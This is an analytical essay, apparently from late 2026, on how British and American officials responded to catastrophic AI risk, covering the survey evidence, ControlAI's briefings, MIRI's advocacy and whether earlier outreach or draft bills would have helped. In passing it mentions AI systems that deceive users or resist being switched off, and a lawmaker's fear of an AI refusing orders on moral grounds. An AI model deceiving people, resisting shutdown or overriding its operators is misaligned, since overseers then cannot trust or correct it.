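The range of proposals that politicians could publicly support had widened. In May 2023 even a six-month pause had little support in the Senate, but in 2026 some serving members of both countries' legislatures wanted to ban the most advanced systems outright. They were a small minority, and neither government agreed with them.

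Officials also had better evidence than in 2023, when they heard mostly about what future models might do and Sunak relied heavily on scientists and company heads. Burnham also consulted the three company heads Sunak had met in Downing Street, speaking to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before his announcement and planning to speak to Sam Altman. But he also had a warning from a state body that had spent three years testing these companies' models, and his government was recording AI-assisted attacks as they happened. He told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

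The governments' actions changed much less than the evidence or the proposals did. Burnham, like Sunak, started with an international meeting and asked companies to cooperate. Trump, like Biden, started with voluntary promises. It is still early, though. Biden's order came more than three months after the promises, and Burnham's announcement is only days old.

### Did the response fade, or did it leave something behind?

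One reading is that the 2023 response was shallow. Officials took up the subject while it was in the news, and most dropped it when coverage faded or another party won an election. A president's signature was enough to end the American reporting duty. Labour did not introduce the law it had promised before taking office. Governments returned to catastrophic risk in 2026 only after a new series of shocks, which suggests that their earlier recognition of the risk was not enough to keep them working on it.

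The other reading is that moods were always going to change, and that the institutions matter more. Burnham gave the best evidence for this when he credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset that is really helping us in this particular moment". The letter he read out was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI, so someone who worked on the 2023 response was in a position to warn a prime minister from the other main party three years later.

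For Britain, the second reading seems right. Burnham might have acted without the institute, since company heads were urging governments to intervene and attackers had just hit one of his departments. But in early 2023 Britain had no public body that could have tested the leading models and sent him such a letter. For the US federal government, the first reading fits better, because the renamed center kept testing models but Trump could still dismiss the danger as a hoax in September 2026. The state laws are a partial exception, since they keep Biden's compute threshold and the idea that developers should give the public some account of extreme risks, although California's legislators also had their own failed bill to build on.

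The institute may also have made it easier for British ministers to put off a law, because they could point to its work when asked what they were doing. Sunak's case for understanding AI before regulating it was reasonable for a government with no testing staff. It is much harder to defend in December 2026, when the government has had three years of the institute's research and its experts have told the prime minister that AI may be advancing faster than the ability to control it.

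## Does the speed of 2023 show that officials had been receptive all along?

The speed of the 2023 response is weak evidence that officials had been receptive all along, because they would probably have moved almost as fast if ChatGPT had changed their minds. Better evidence comes from a survey of American local officials taken before and after ChatGPT's release, and from the accounts of people who went to see politicians and their staff. These suggest that most officials had no firm opinion about catastrophic risk and were willing to listen, but that far fewer were ready to act.

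### The argument from speed

Someone who thinks the field waited too long could argue as follows:

1. Officials took up catastrophic AI risk within months of ChatGPT's release.
2. Deep scepticism does not disappear within months.
3. So officials were already receptive, and lacked only a credible person to approach them.

The first premise is true of Downing Street and the White House, and less true of the Senate. The second sounds right because it fits the subjects politicians usually argue about. A senator who has opposed gun control for 20 years seldom changes position after one news story, because voters and donors would object.

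But hardly any official had a public position on AI and extinction in 2022, so few had to contradict themselves publicly when they changed their minds. Much of the doubt was also about a factual question, how soon machines would be able to do the things people do, and ChatGPT was evidence on that. Someone who doubted that a computer could write a decent letter could test it in an afternoon.

A large enough shock can move even officials who already have a position. In early March 2020, British ministers were keeping schools open despite Covid, but they closed them before the end of the month. This reversal doesn't show that they had favoured closing schools all along.

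The conclusion also goes further than the premises. An official who is not a sceptic may have no opinion. A receptive official may need more than a visit before acting, such as a specific measure to support or voters who have heard of the subject.

Senator Josh Hawley suggested a different explanation in his opening remarks on 16 May 2023, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. "A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing," he said, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". This isn't literally true, since Ted Cruz had chaired a Senate hearing on AI in 2016, but Hawley was probably right that a hearing on chatbots would have attracted few senators before the public had used one.

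His remark is good evidence that ChatGPT put AI on the Senate's agenda, but much weaker evidence of what senators would have thought of a warning in 2022, because politicians ignore many dangers they believe are real.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how little the speed proves. Suppose there are only two explanations. Either officials were latently receptive before ChatGPT, or the shock of ChatGPT and the publicity around it made them receptive. Start with even odds. Suppose that fast uptake had a probability of 0.9 if officials were latently receptive, and 0.7 if the shock created their receptiveness. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability of latent receptiveness:

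(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

Learning that officials moved fast has raised the figure by only six points.

Now add the record from before 2023, when most officials who heard a warning listened and did very little. Suppose such weak responses had a probability of 0.3 if officials were latently receptive, and 0.8 if they were not. Starting from the unrounded result of the first step:

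(0.5625 × 0.3) / (0.5625 × 0.3 + 0.4375 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

With these numbers, the two pieces of evidence together count against latent receptiveness. The table changes one input at a time.

| Invented inputs | After the speed of 2023 | After the earlier responses as well |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 56% | 33% |
| A shock alone would seldom work so fast (0.3 instead of 0.7) | 75% | 53% |
| Even receptive officials would probably have done little before 2023 (0.7 instead of 0.3) | 56% | 53% |
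| Start at 75% for latent receptiveness instead of 50% | 79% | 59% |
| Start at 25% | 30% | 14% |

The size of the update depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If fast uptake had been unlikely under both explanations, at 0.09 and 0.07, the first step would still give 56%. Anyone who relies on the speed therefore has to show that ChatGPT alone would seldom have produced such a quick response, which is the second premise. The starting odds also matter a good deal, and people who worked in the field before 2023 disagree about them.

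I would be most suspicious of the 0.3.

The 0.3 rests on the assumption that receptive officials would usually have done more than they did. But the people who warned them before 2023 rarely asked for a specific measure and rarely came back, and a receptive minister whom nobody asks for anything looks much like a sceptical one. Raising the 0.3 to 0.7 brings the final figure back to 53%. If the earlier efforts were so weak that both kinds of official would have responded in the same way, the earlier record is not evidence either way, and the figure stays at 56%.

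The example also makes no distinction among officials, when some were surely receptive and others were not. A more useful question is how many were receptive, and to what.

### What congressional staff said in May and June 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* reports that one advocate had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in those two months. The advocate, who worked at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its one-sentence statement on extinction, consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before going to Washington. Several encouraged the trip, most found the question confusing, and one fairly prominent person said not to go.

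The advocate had no special access and got the meetings mainly by sending a short mass email to technology policy staff. Most who replied were in fairly junior posts.

Most of the officials had no strong opinion, though the advocate had half expected them to say that extinction sounded like science fiction. They were grateful that somebody would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Some could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and others were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

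Only about 10% of offices were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's, which is five to seven offices if every meeting was with a different one. The advocate counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help a bill along. The advocate met two members of Congress through their staff.

This is one person's account of their own work, and it has several limits:

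- Staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, as the advocate pointed out, so they would not have said that a meeting was a waste of time.
- Staff who thought the subject was silly could ignore the email, so the meetings over-represent the curious.
- The advocate seldom emphasised loss of control, and usually mentioned it as one item in a longer list of threats.
- All the meetings took place after ChatGPT's release, and some came after the extinction statement, which the advocate then cited.

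Still, staff who had no settled view after six months of publicity probably had none in 2021 either. There was little deep scepticism to overcome, which is evidence against the field's old fear of ridicule.

Getting a meeting would have been harder in 2021. The advocate doubted that an email about any other issue would have produced so many replies, because AI was "very hot right now". So ChatGPT may have done more to get advocates meetings than to change how staff reacted in them. But it may also have made the warning easier to believe, and it isn't possible to separate the two effects using only meetings held after its release.

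### A survey from before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares officials' answers to the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in April and May 2022, about six months before the release, and another 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023.

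| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

More than half of these officials already wanted regulation in 2022, when few people outside the industry had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Support that year was already about three quarters of its 2023 level, and it rose 18 points between the two years. Both explanations are therefore partly right for regulation in general. Among Republicans, support rose 25 points, from a minority to a majority, although the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant.

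ChatGPT was not necessarily the cause. The second round of the survey ran from a week before Sam Altman's Senate hearing until three weeks after the extinction statement, so respondents had also heard many warnings.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Support for specific policies did not change significantly either. This suggests that after ChatGPT, officials became more willing to say that the government should deal with dangers they already expected.

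One result suggests that officials' views did change. In an earlier version of the paper, Hatz and colleagues also reported what overall effect officials expected AI to have up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%. The 20-point rise in negative answers is hard to dismiss, although the question was part of a separate experiment, so it is less straightforward evidence than the other results.

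The survey may also have missed smaller changes on particular harms. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and the researchers applied a strict statistical test because they made many comparisons. They add that six months may have been too short for officials to revise their views fully.

The larger difficulty is that people can want AI regulated without fearing a catastrophe. The most popular policy in the survey was stricter data privacy, with 80% support. The main result closest to catastrophic risk is that 56% thought AI would make war between great powers more likely. None of the main results concerns extinction or loss of control.

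Local officials also have no say over how companies train frontier models. Most of them (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel well enough informed to make any. Senators and ministers have more expert staff and hear from more lobbyists, so their opinions may have moved differently.

### ControlAI's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI has done the most to test how politicians respond when asked to take a position. In late 2024 it began briefing members of the UK's legislatures one by one, starting with no contacts. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

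ControlAI asked each lawmaker it briefed to support a public statement. According to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, staff and MPs who saw the statement early on all said that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up.

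| Date | ControlAI's reported results |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 British parliamentarians briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings in Britain, over 100 supporters |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed across several countries, and over 90 US congressional offices |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 British supporters, 93 of them at Westminster |
| November 2026 | Over 135 Canadian lawmakers briefed, over 40 public supporters in Canada |

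The March figures come from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The Canadian figures, which represent nearly a third of that country's parliament, come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Ishual held the Canadian briefings alone, starting in July 2025.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza, reports that about 48.5% of the British politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranks it among the fastest. Its writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded.

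How the campaigns rank depends on what you count. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. That took ControlAI about 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in about 12. But the People's Pledge had famous backers and a cause that most voters already supported, and ControlAI had neither.

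A signature also means a little less than it seems to. The statement correctly reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it does not itself say that AI might cause extinction. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to deliver the binding rules it had promised. An opposition MP could sign mainly to embarrass ministers over the broken promise. Even so, every supporter agreed to be publicly associated with the word "extinction", and dozens of people in politics would not do that if it still made them look absurd.

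The campaign cannot show what would have happened in 2019. It relied on the statement by scientists and company heads, which did not exist then, and it followed a summit at which the British government had already acknowledged the risk. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

But most of the signatures came while British ministers were putting off a law and the international summits were turning to other subjects, so official interest alone does not explain the campaign's progress. According to lgonza, when the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. More than a year after the Bletchley summit, then, many British politicians were willing to take a public position but had not done so, or needed only one meeting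 to become willing.

The people who gave the early advice about the word "extinction" knew Parliament well and were confident about what politicians would tolerate, but they were wrong. The field had similar expectations in 2016 and hardly tested them.

### Listening, believing and acting

"Receptive" can mean that officials are willing to listen to a warning, privately believe it, or are willing to act on it. The evidence for each is quite different.

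The evidence that officials had been receptive is strongest for their willingness to listen. Staff and parliamentarians who accepted a meeting were nearly always polite and often eager, and party made little difference in Britain. The evidence from before ChatGPT is thinner, but Barack Obama and several state governors listened to Elon Musk. Officials often lacked information rather than sympathy, and those who did not know the basic facts had not considered the argument and rejected it. García Martínez found parliamentarians very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

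Private belief is harder to measure, because politicians have reasons to hide or feign worry. Hillary Clinton's memoir suggests that at least one leading politician was alarmed years before ChatGPT, and some of the congressional staff seemed worried before the advocate arrived. Nobody knows how common such worry was in 2019.

What politicians say about AI among themselves is not much easier to interpret. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Min's office, reports that a roundtable held by members of a House of Representatives subcommittee in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential". But the members also worried about AI-generated pornography and federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots. One feared that an AI would object on moral grounds and stop American forces from using lethal force, which is almost the opposite of fearing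 that an AI will go rogue and kill people.

The evidence is weakest that officials were willing to act. Many staff in 2023 were worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it and did not expect the member they worked for to do so either. They were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. The advocate estimated that a typical staffer had about a hundred priorities, which may help explain this. Legislatures are also slow by design. Dick Durbin said at the May 2023 hearing that the Senate's founders had meant it to "slow things down".

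The number of bills is a poor guide to whether this had changed. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191 and passed 14, many on narrow subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising. Politicians were clearly willing to act on AI, but mostly on the aspects voters could already see.

In Britain, support shrinks at each step from listening to making law. ControlAI had 125 supporters in May 2026. In March, 11 MPs had sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament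 gives them little time. Stan reported that the government refused to support Sobel's bill.

Broad signs of willingness to act first appeared in Congress more than three years after ChatGPT's release. In September 2026, after "years of limited actions", dozens of members from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senators took three and a half years to get from liking Altman's proposal for licences to a bill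 of this kind, and Congress has not passed it.

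## Would earlier outreach have been premature, or would it have prepared the ground?

Earlier lobbying and public campaigning would probably have been premature, but earlier preparation would not have been. A 2019 campaign for a frontier AI law would have had few supporters, no agreed proposal and no product that voters could try. But in 2023 officials asked for practical things that a handful of people could have written beforehand, and almost nobody had written them.

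### Four kinds of outreach

People who disagree about the timing often have different activities in mind.

- *Public campaigning* tries to persuade voters, for example through protests, popular books and the press.
- *Lobbying* asks officials to adopt a particular law or policy.
- *Quiet briefing* explains the risk to officials in private, without asking them to do much about it.
- *Preparation* means training people who could advise a government, and writing the bills, briefing papers and test plans that officials may one day want. It does not require any official to be interested yet.

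A public campaign is riskier than a private briefing or a draft bill because people remember who ran it if it fails. A failed briefing wastes little time, and an unwanted draft can be set aside. Elon Musk's 2017 speech to the governors was a public appeal without a draft bill, so it is a poor guide to what briefing and drafting could have achieved. What Kingdon called softening up is mostly briefing and preparation.

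### There was little to ask for

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with other experienced people. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm and whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. People cannot responsibly lobby for a law that slows AI progress if they do not know whether slower progress is safer.

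Muehlhauser was sceptical of early lobbying but in favour of preparing people. He advised them to build up experience and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came before 2100.

In a comment on *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, weeatquince objected that working out which policies to pursue looked neglected rather than hard. Staff at several institutes had told the commenter that nobody was doing it. The commenter had found it fairly easy to identify sensible short-term goals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions.

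Twenty-one months later, Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* because so many people were asking him for such a list. It included licences for frontier models, tracking of advanced chips, compulsory incident reports and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He wrote that none of the ideas was original and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to put into effect immediately.

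Participants in the online discussion of the 2023 meetings with congressional staff disagreed about what had changed. One thought the field had only recently worked out what to ask for, and knew of somebody who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had nothing for them to request. Another thought ChatGPT had mostly prompted people to share ideas they already had, and that these ideas were still not very concrete.

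The second view fits the evidence better, since the survey of AI governance specialists in autumn 2022 already listed 53 possible goals. The field had ideas but no agreement and no legal text. Agreement might have taken years of research, but drafting does not require it, because a lawyer can write both a licensing bill and a much milder reporting bill before anyone chooses between them. The lack of policy asks was therefore a good reason not to lobby in 2019, but also a reason to start drafting.

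### The warning might have sounded absurd

Anyone who spoke publicly about AI risk before ChatGPT was in danger of ridicule, and a poor messenger could increase that danger. One participant in the discussion of the congressional meetings was among the first people to take AI risk to Washington, in 2018, and said they did badly because they lacked the social skills the job required. If a technical field had sent its own members to charm politicians that year, it might have left a bad impression that was hard to correct.

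But people in the field seem to have expected more ridicule than they got. MIRI (2024) wrote in its January strategy update that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about existential risk in 2023 than it had expected. Its head, Malo Bourgon, recalled that Chuck Schumer opened the Senate forum by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe, while senators and staff took notes. MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of the research it was known for. It had previously placed more hope in a technical solution because an enforceable international halt to AI development seemed so hard to achieve.

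MIRI's surprise shows that it had misjudged officials, but doesn't show when they became receptive. MIRI's own explanation was that ChatGPT and other events of 2023 had changed what people were willing to discuss.

In May 2024, MIRI explained why it would not soften its message. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save up credibility. MIRI argued that many other groups were already doing that, and that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood the whole danger. It also made the smaller request that governments and companies build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decide to.

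Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued more fully for candour with officials in 2025. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares reports that the officials he has talked to since mid-2023 have responded far better to direct discussion of superintelligence than to subjects such as deepfakes. People who agree to dinner with Soares are not a random sample, but he also collected praise for his book from people with no previous connection to him.

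Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew opposite lessons from the veto. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if its sponsors had weakened it further. Soares thought the sponsors had been too timid. He argued that people who truly feared extinction would not ask for annual reports, so politicians assumed the bill had another purpose, such as protecting established companies. Soares accepted that the evidence fitted both views. Newsom signed a narrower bill the following year, which gives the friend's view some support.

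The friend also pointed out that candour working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023, a caveat that Soares included in a footnote and that applies even more to 2019.

An argument that persuades politicians in private may also fail with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the extinction argument worked in ControlAI's briefings, but argues that it will not get ordinary voters to organise or write letters. It cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This weakens the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, although it does not show how officials would divide their limited time.

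### An early alarm might have used up credibility

In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, worried that the field's outreach had been "too successful too soon". He thought AI that could cause extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI and some everyday harms, but no catastrophe. The politicians who had spoken up in 2023 would look foolish and be harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. He did not think the outreach had been a mistake. He wanted advocates to say openly that the danger might be decades away, and to stay on good terms with researchers working on present harms, because those researchers might look right in five years.

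If outreach in 2023 risked being too early, outreach in 2016 would have been worse, because it would have been followed by seven more years in which nothing terrible happened. This is probably the best argument against an early public campaign.

Others replied at the time that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would call the 2023 warnings silly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was quite possible. Both sides have been partly right so far, since politicians tired of the subject but returned to it with more alarm in 2026.

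A warning can damage the credibility of the people who give it if it predicts something by a set date, as "AI will be dangerous within five years" does. "Governments should keep track of what AI can do" has no date on which it could be proved wrong, and officials can act on it whatever they think about extinction.

A reader of MIRI's strategy update raised a similar problem. If MIRI insisted that controlling advanced AI was extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. MIRI staff replied that their case did not rest entirely on that claim, but that they believed it and thought it honest to say so.

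### OpenAI's early alarm in 2019

The closest thing to a trial of early public alarm was OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse, and at first it released only part of the technology. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, looks back on the episode in *Import AI 375* (2024).

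Many people thought OpenAI's warning was odd marketing, a breach of academic norms or the work of naive young people. The misuses it described did all happen, but mostly with much better systems released years later, and they have done less damage than OpenAI feared. Clark concludes that people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will do but are poor at predicting when, on what scale and how much harm will result. Clark also thinks the warning was harder to trust because OpenAI had tested only some of its claims. A study compared the model's fake news articles with real ones, but no experiment supported the claim about impersonation.

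The announcement may even have backfired. Other groups built and released similar models, and Clark suspects some did so to prove OpenAI wrong. He thinks fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it. This is a guess, since researchers had many other reasons to build language models.

This is good evidence that an early alarm invites ridicule and perhaps imitation, but weaker evidence that the ridicule lasts. Clark went on to testify to Congress and attended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, so being mocked in 2019 did not exclude him from policy discussions once governments became interested. The warning was also about misuse of one existing model, and it was addressed mainly to researchers and the public. Telling a minister privately about a more distant danger might have gone quite differently.

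### Early rules might have fitted the wrong technology

A rule written in 2019 to restrict models like GPT-2 would have failed because regulators could not have controlled something that almost any hobbyist could soon afford. Training GPT-2 cost around $50,000 in 2019, by the estimate Clark uses, and about $250 five years later. A law from the early 2000s might have been even less suitable. According to a participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, people then commonly imagined a single brilliant programmer building advanced AI in a basement, so a law based on that picture might have ignored large companies.

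By 2020 a rule based on training compute would have aged better, though not well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. If Congress had used the same margin above GPT-3 in 2020, the threshold would have been 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4's estimated compute was about 13 times that amount. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would also have exceeded the threshold, by a factor of four, although Biden's order would not have covered it.

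The outdated rule would therefore have caught the frontier models, along with many less capable ones. If developers only had to send in a report, this would be a nuisance that officials could fix by raising the threshold. If they needed a licence or faced a ban, it could be expensive, particularly for small developers and universities. Early rules that restricted companies were thus a much bigger gamble than rules that only required information.

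Clark also objects to early rules because, he argues, governments rarely give back power once they have it, so he opposed licences and new agencies built around one confident forecast. Biden's reporting duty is a counterexample, because Trump revoked it after less than 15 months, but a law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo. Clark works for a company that licences would bind, though many people with no such interest share his concern.

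When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it also called on governments to monitor AI's effects on society and measure its capabilities more systematically. Clark still thought this was right five years later. A government that had followed the advice would have had several years' practice at testing language models by 2023. Britain instead had to recruit a testing team, negotiate access to models and organise a summit in the same few months.

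### Why was the field unprepared?

In mid-2023 a reader of an online forum on AI risk asked why the field had gone 20 years without planning for the moment when the public became interested. The reader imagined having accessible explanations for different audiences, media training, political contacts and answers to the obvious objections ready in advance. The reader said they were asking only for this preparation, not for an earlier campaign.

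Several people objected that this was hindsight, since many futures had been possible and the field might have prepared for the wrong one. One added that a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which arguments they would need to answer. The reader accepted the point about hindsight.

Some preparation would have been useful in nearly any future, even if a detailed plan might have been premature. One participant, who was writing a book on AI safety for non-specialists, thought a donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and biological risks. Money was not the obstacle, given how much Open Philanthropy was already spending on AI risk.

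The participant who credited 20 years of groundwork with making AI risk respectable denied that the field had failed, citing sympathetic newspaper coverage and British funding for safety research. The participant was partly right. The groundwork had produced experts, including the researchers who signed the extinction statement and the RAND staff who helped with Biden's executive order, but far fewer draft laws and very little that a busy official could read in an evening.

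There were also few people to do the work. A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion there in about 2019, when staff could see growing hostility between AI ethics researchers, who studied present harms, and AI safety researchers. The researcher expected the quarrel to escalate sharply once worries about AI went mainstream, and suggested that each side attend the other's conferences and explain its concerns in the other's language, but nobody had time. The institute had dozens of subjects that each deserved an organisation, yet such work got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's attention.

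The researcher still thought the staff had made the right choice. Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read. But the prediction was accurate. The dispute over whether to prioritize present or future harms dominated criticism of the Bletchley summit, and Kamala Harris built her London speech around it. A few joint papers in 2019 would not have settled that dispute, though they might have left the two sides less suspicious of each other.

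The field's norms also discouraged outreach. When some researchers ran a competition in 2022 for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk, other members of their forum objected that it looked like political advocacy. One organiser thought the norm against advocacy was reasonable for a research community but had discouraged people who wanted to do work that many members later called necessary. Another participant pointed out, as a reason for caution, that OpenAI had been founded in response to AI risk and had sped up AI development.

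### Two people who saw it coming, or half saw it

Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, cut back his technical research and began writing for wider audiences before ChatGPT was released. He told the forum that in 2022 he had expected a flood of interest, partly because language models were about to become good enough to threaten Google's search business. He had also been at a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming anxious about AI. He finished one paper early and held it for months, until the release of GPT-4 gave people a reason to read it. He thought he had published another about a year too soon.

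Some of this work was useful almost at once. The advocate from Hendrycks's center who met congressional staff in May and June 2023 remembered drawing on Hendrycks's overview of catastrophic risks to explain them. Hendrycks had begun the overview only the previous winter. This suggests that a year's preparation can help a lot, at least for someone who correctly guesses when it will be needed.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had also expected the subject to go mainstream. He chose to work inside a company, where he could advise people who made important decisions, and in 2023 he thought this had gone fairly well. He wished the field had prepared more "huge asks", but did not regret the lack of an earlier campaign.

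### What officials wanted in 2023 and could not get

Two episodes from 2023 show what earlier work might have supplied. Many congressional staff asked a visiting advocate for draft legislation, preferably a short text written like a bill, but there was none to give them. British officials asked AI companies for model weights, then found that the tests they had in mind did not require them.

Drafting the bills would have taken a small share of the field's workforce. A team of four working for a year would have been about 4% of the roughly 100 people worldwide who worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy in 2022. The team would have needed to revise the drafts as models changed and to choose among ideas on which the field disagreed. It would have been sensible to start with a reporting duty and a duty to disclose serious incidents, because both are useful whether the danger is near or far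 off.

The benefit of earlier outreach is less certain. Few of the offices the advocate visited were considering AI legislation, so a bill drafted in advance would probably not have become law in 2023, though senators might have introduced a serious licensing bill sooner. The executive order is a more encouraging example because, if Politico was right about RAND's drafts, experts had text ready for officials who already had the power to use it.

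Advocates have since shown that they can help draft legislation. ControlAI drafted a bill for a British MP, and Congressman Brad Sherman's office says he developed the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* in consultation with Soares.

Britain's difficulty over access to model weights was mainly a lack of practice. Even in November 2023, TIME reported, Sunak did not say whether governments would receive the weights or only use the models through an interface. A few researchers could have worked through the question two years earlier by running trial tests on GPT-3, which OpenAI was already offering to outside users, and noting what access each test required. The AI Security Institute has since described the access its work on safeguards needs. To test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it used tools that the companies do not release and details of how their safeguards work, which is much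 more than an ordinary customer gets but well short of the weights.

Preparing earlier would probably have taken less work than drafting a bill, though GPT-3 was too weak to reveal much about biological weapons, so the first list of requirements would have been incomplete. Preparation could have helped Britain avoid a clumsy request, but it would not have made the companies agree. Only a law could have given Britain a right to access the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that standards for access to frontier models are still fragmented and that companies set them case by case. Anthropic gave the institute a preview of one model in April 2026 but withheld another in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

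The table gives a judgement on each kind of outreach for the years before ChatGPT.

| | What it might have achieved | Main cost or risk | Premature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaigning | Some familiarity with the idea | Ridicule, and weariness if nothing happened for years | Probably |
| Lobbying for restrictive laws | Very little | Rules that fitted the wrong technology | Yes |
| Lobbying for monitoring and reports | A small testing team, or a narrow reporting duty | Staff time, and rules that need updating | Perhaps not after about 2020 |
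| Quiet briefing | A few informed officials, and lines in official documents | Poor messengers | No, but the effect would have been small |
| Preparation | Draft bills, access plans and trained advisers | A few of the field's scarce staff | No |

The middle row is the most doubtful. Officials in 2016 agreed on paper to monitor progress towards general AI and then seem to have dropped it. They might have dropped a more detailed request too, although nobody went back to remind them of the first one.

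### Climate science before 1988

Climate change shows what a long period of groundwork can and cannot do. In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. But they had almost no action to request. They discussed making the Earth reflect more sunlight, for instance by spreading bright particles on the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel.

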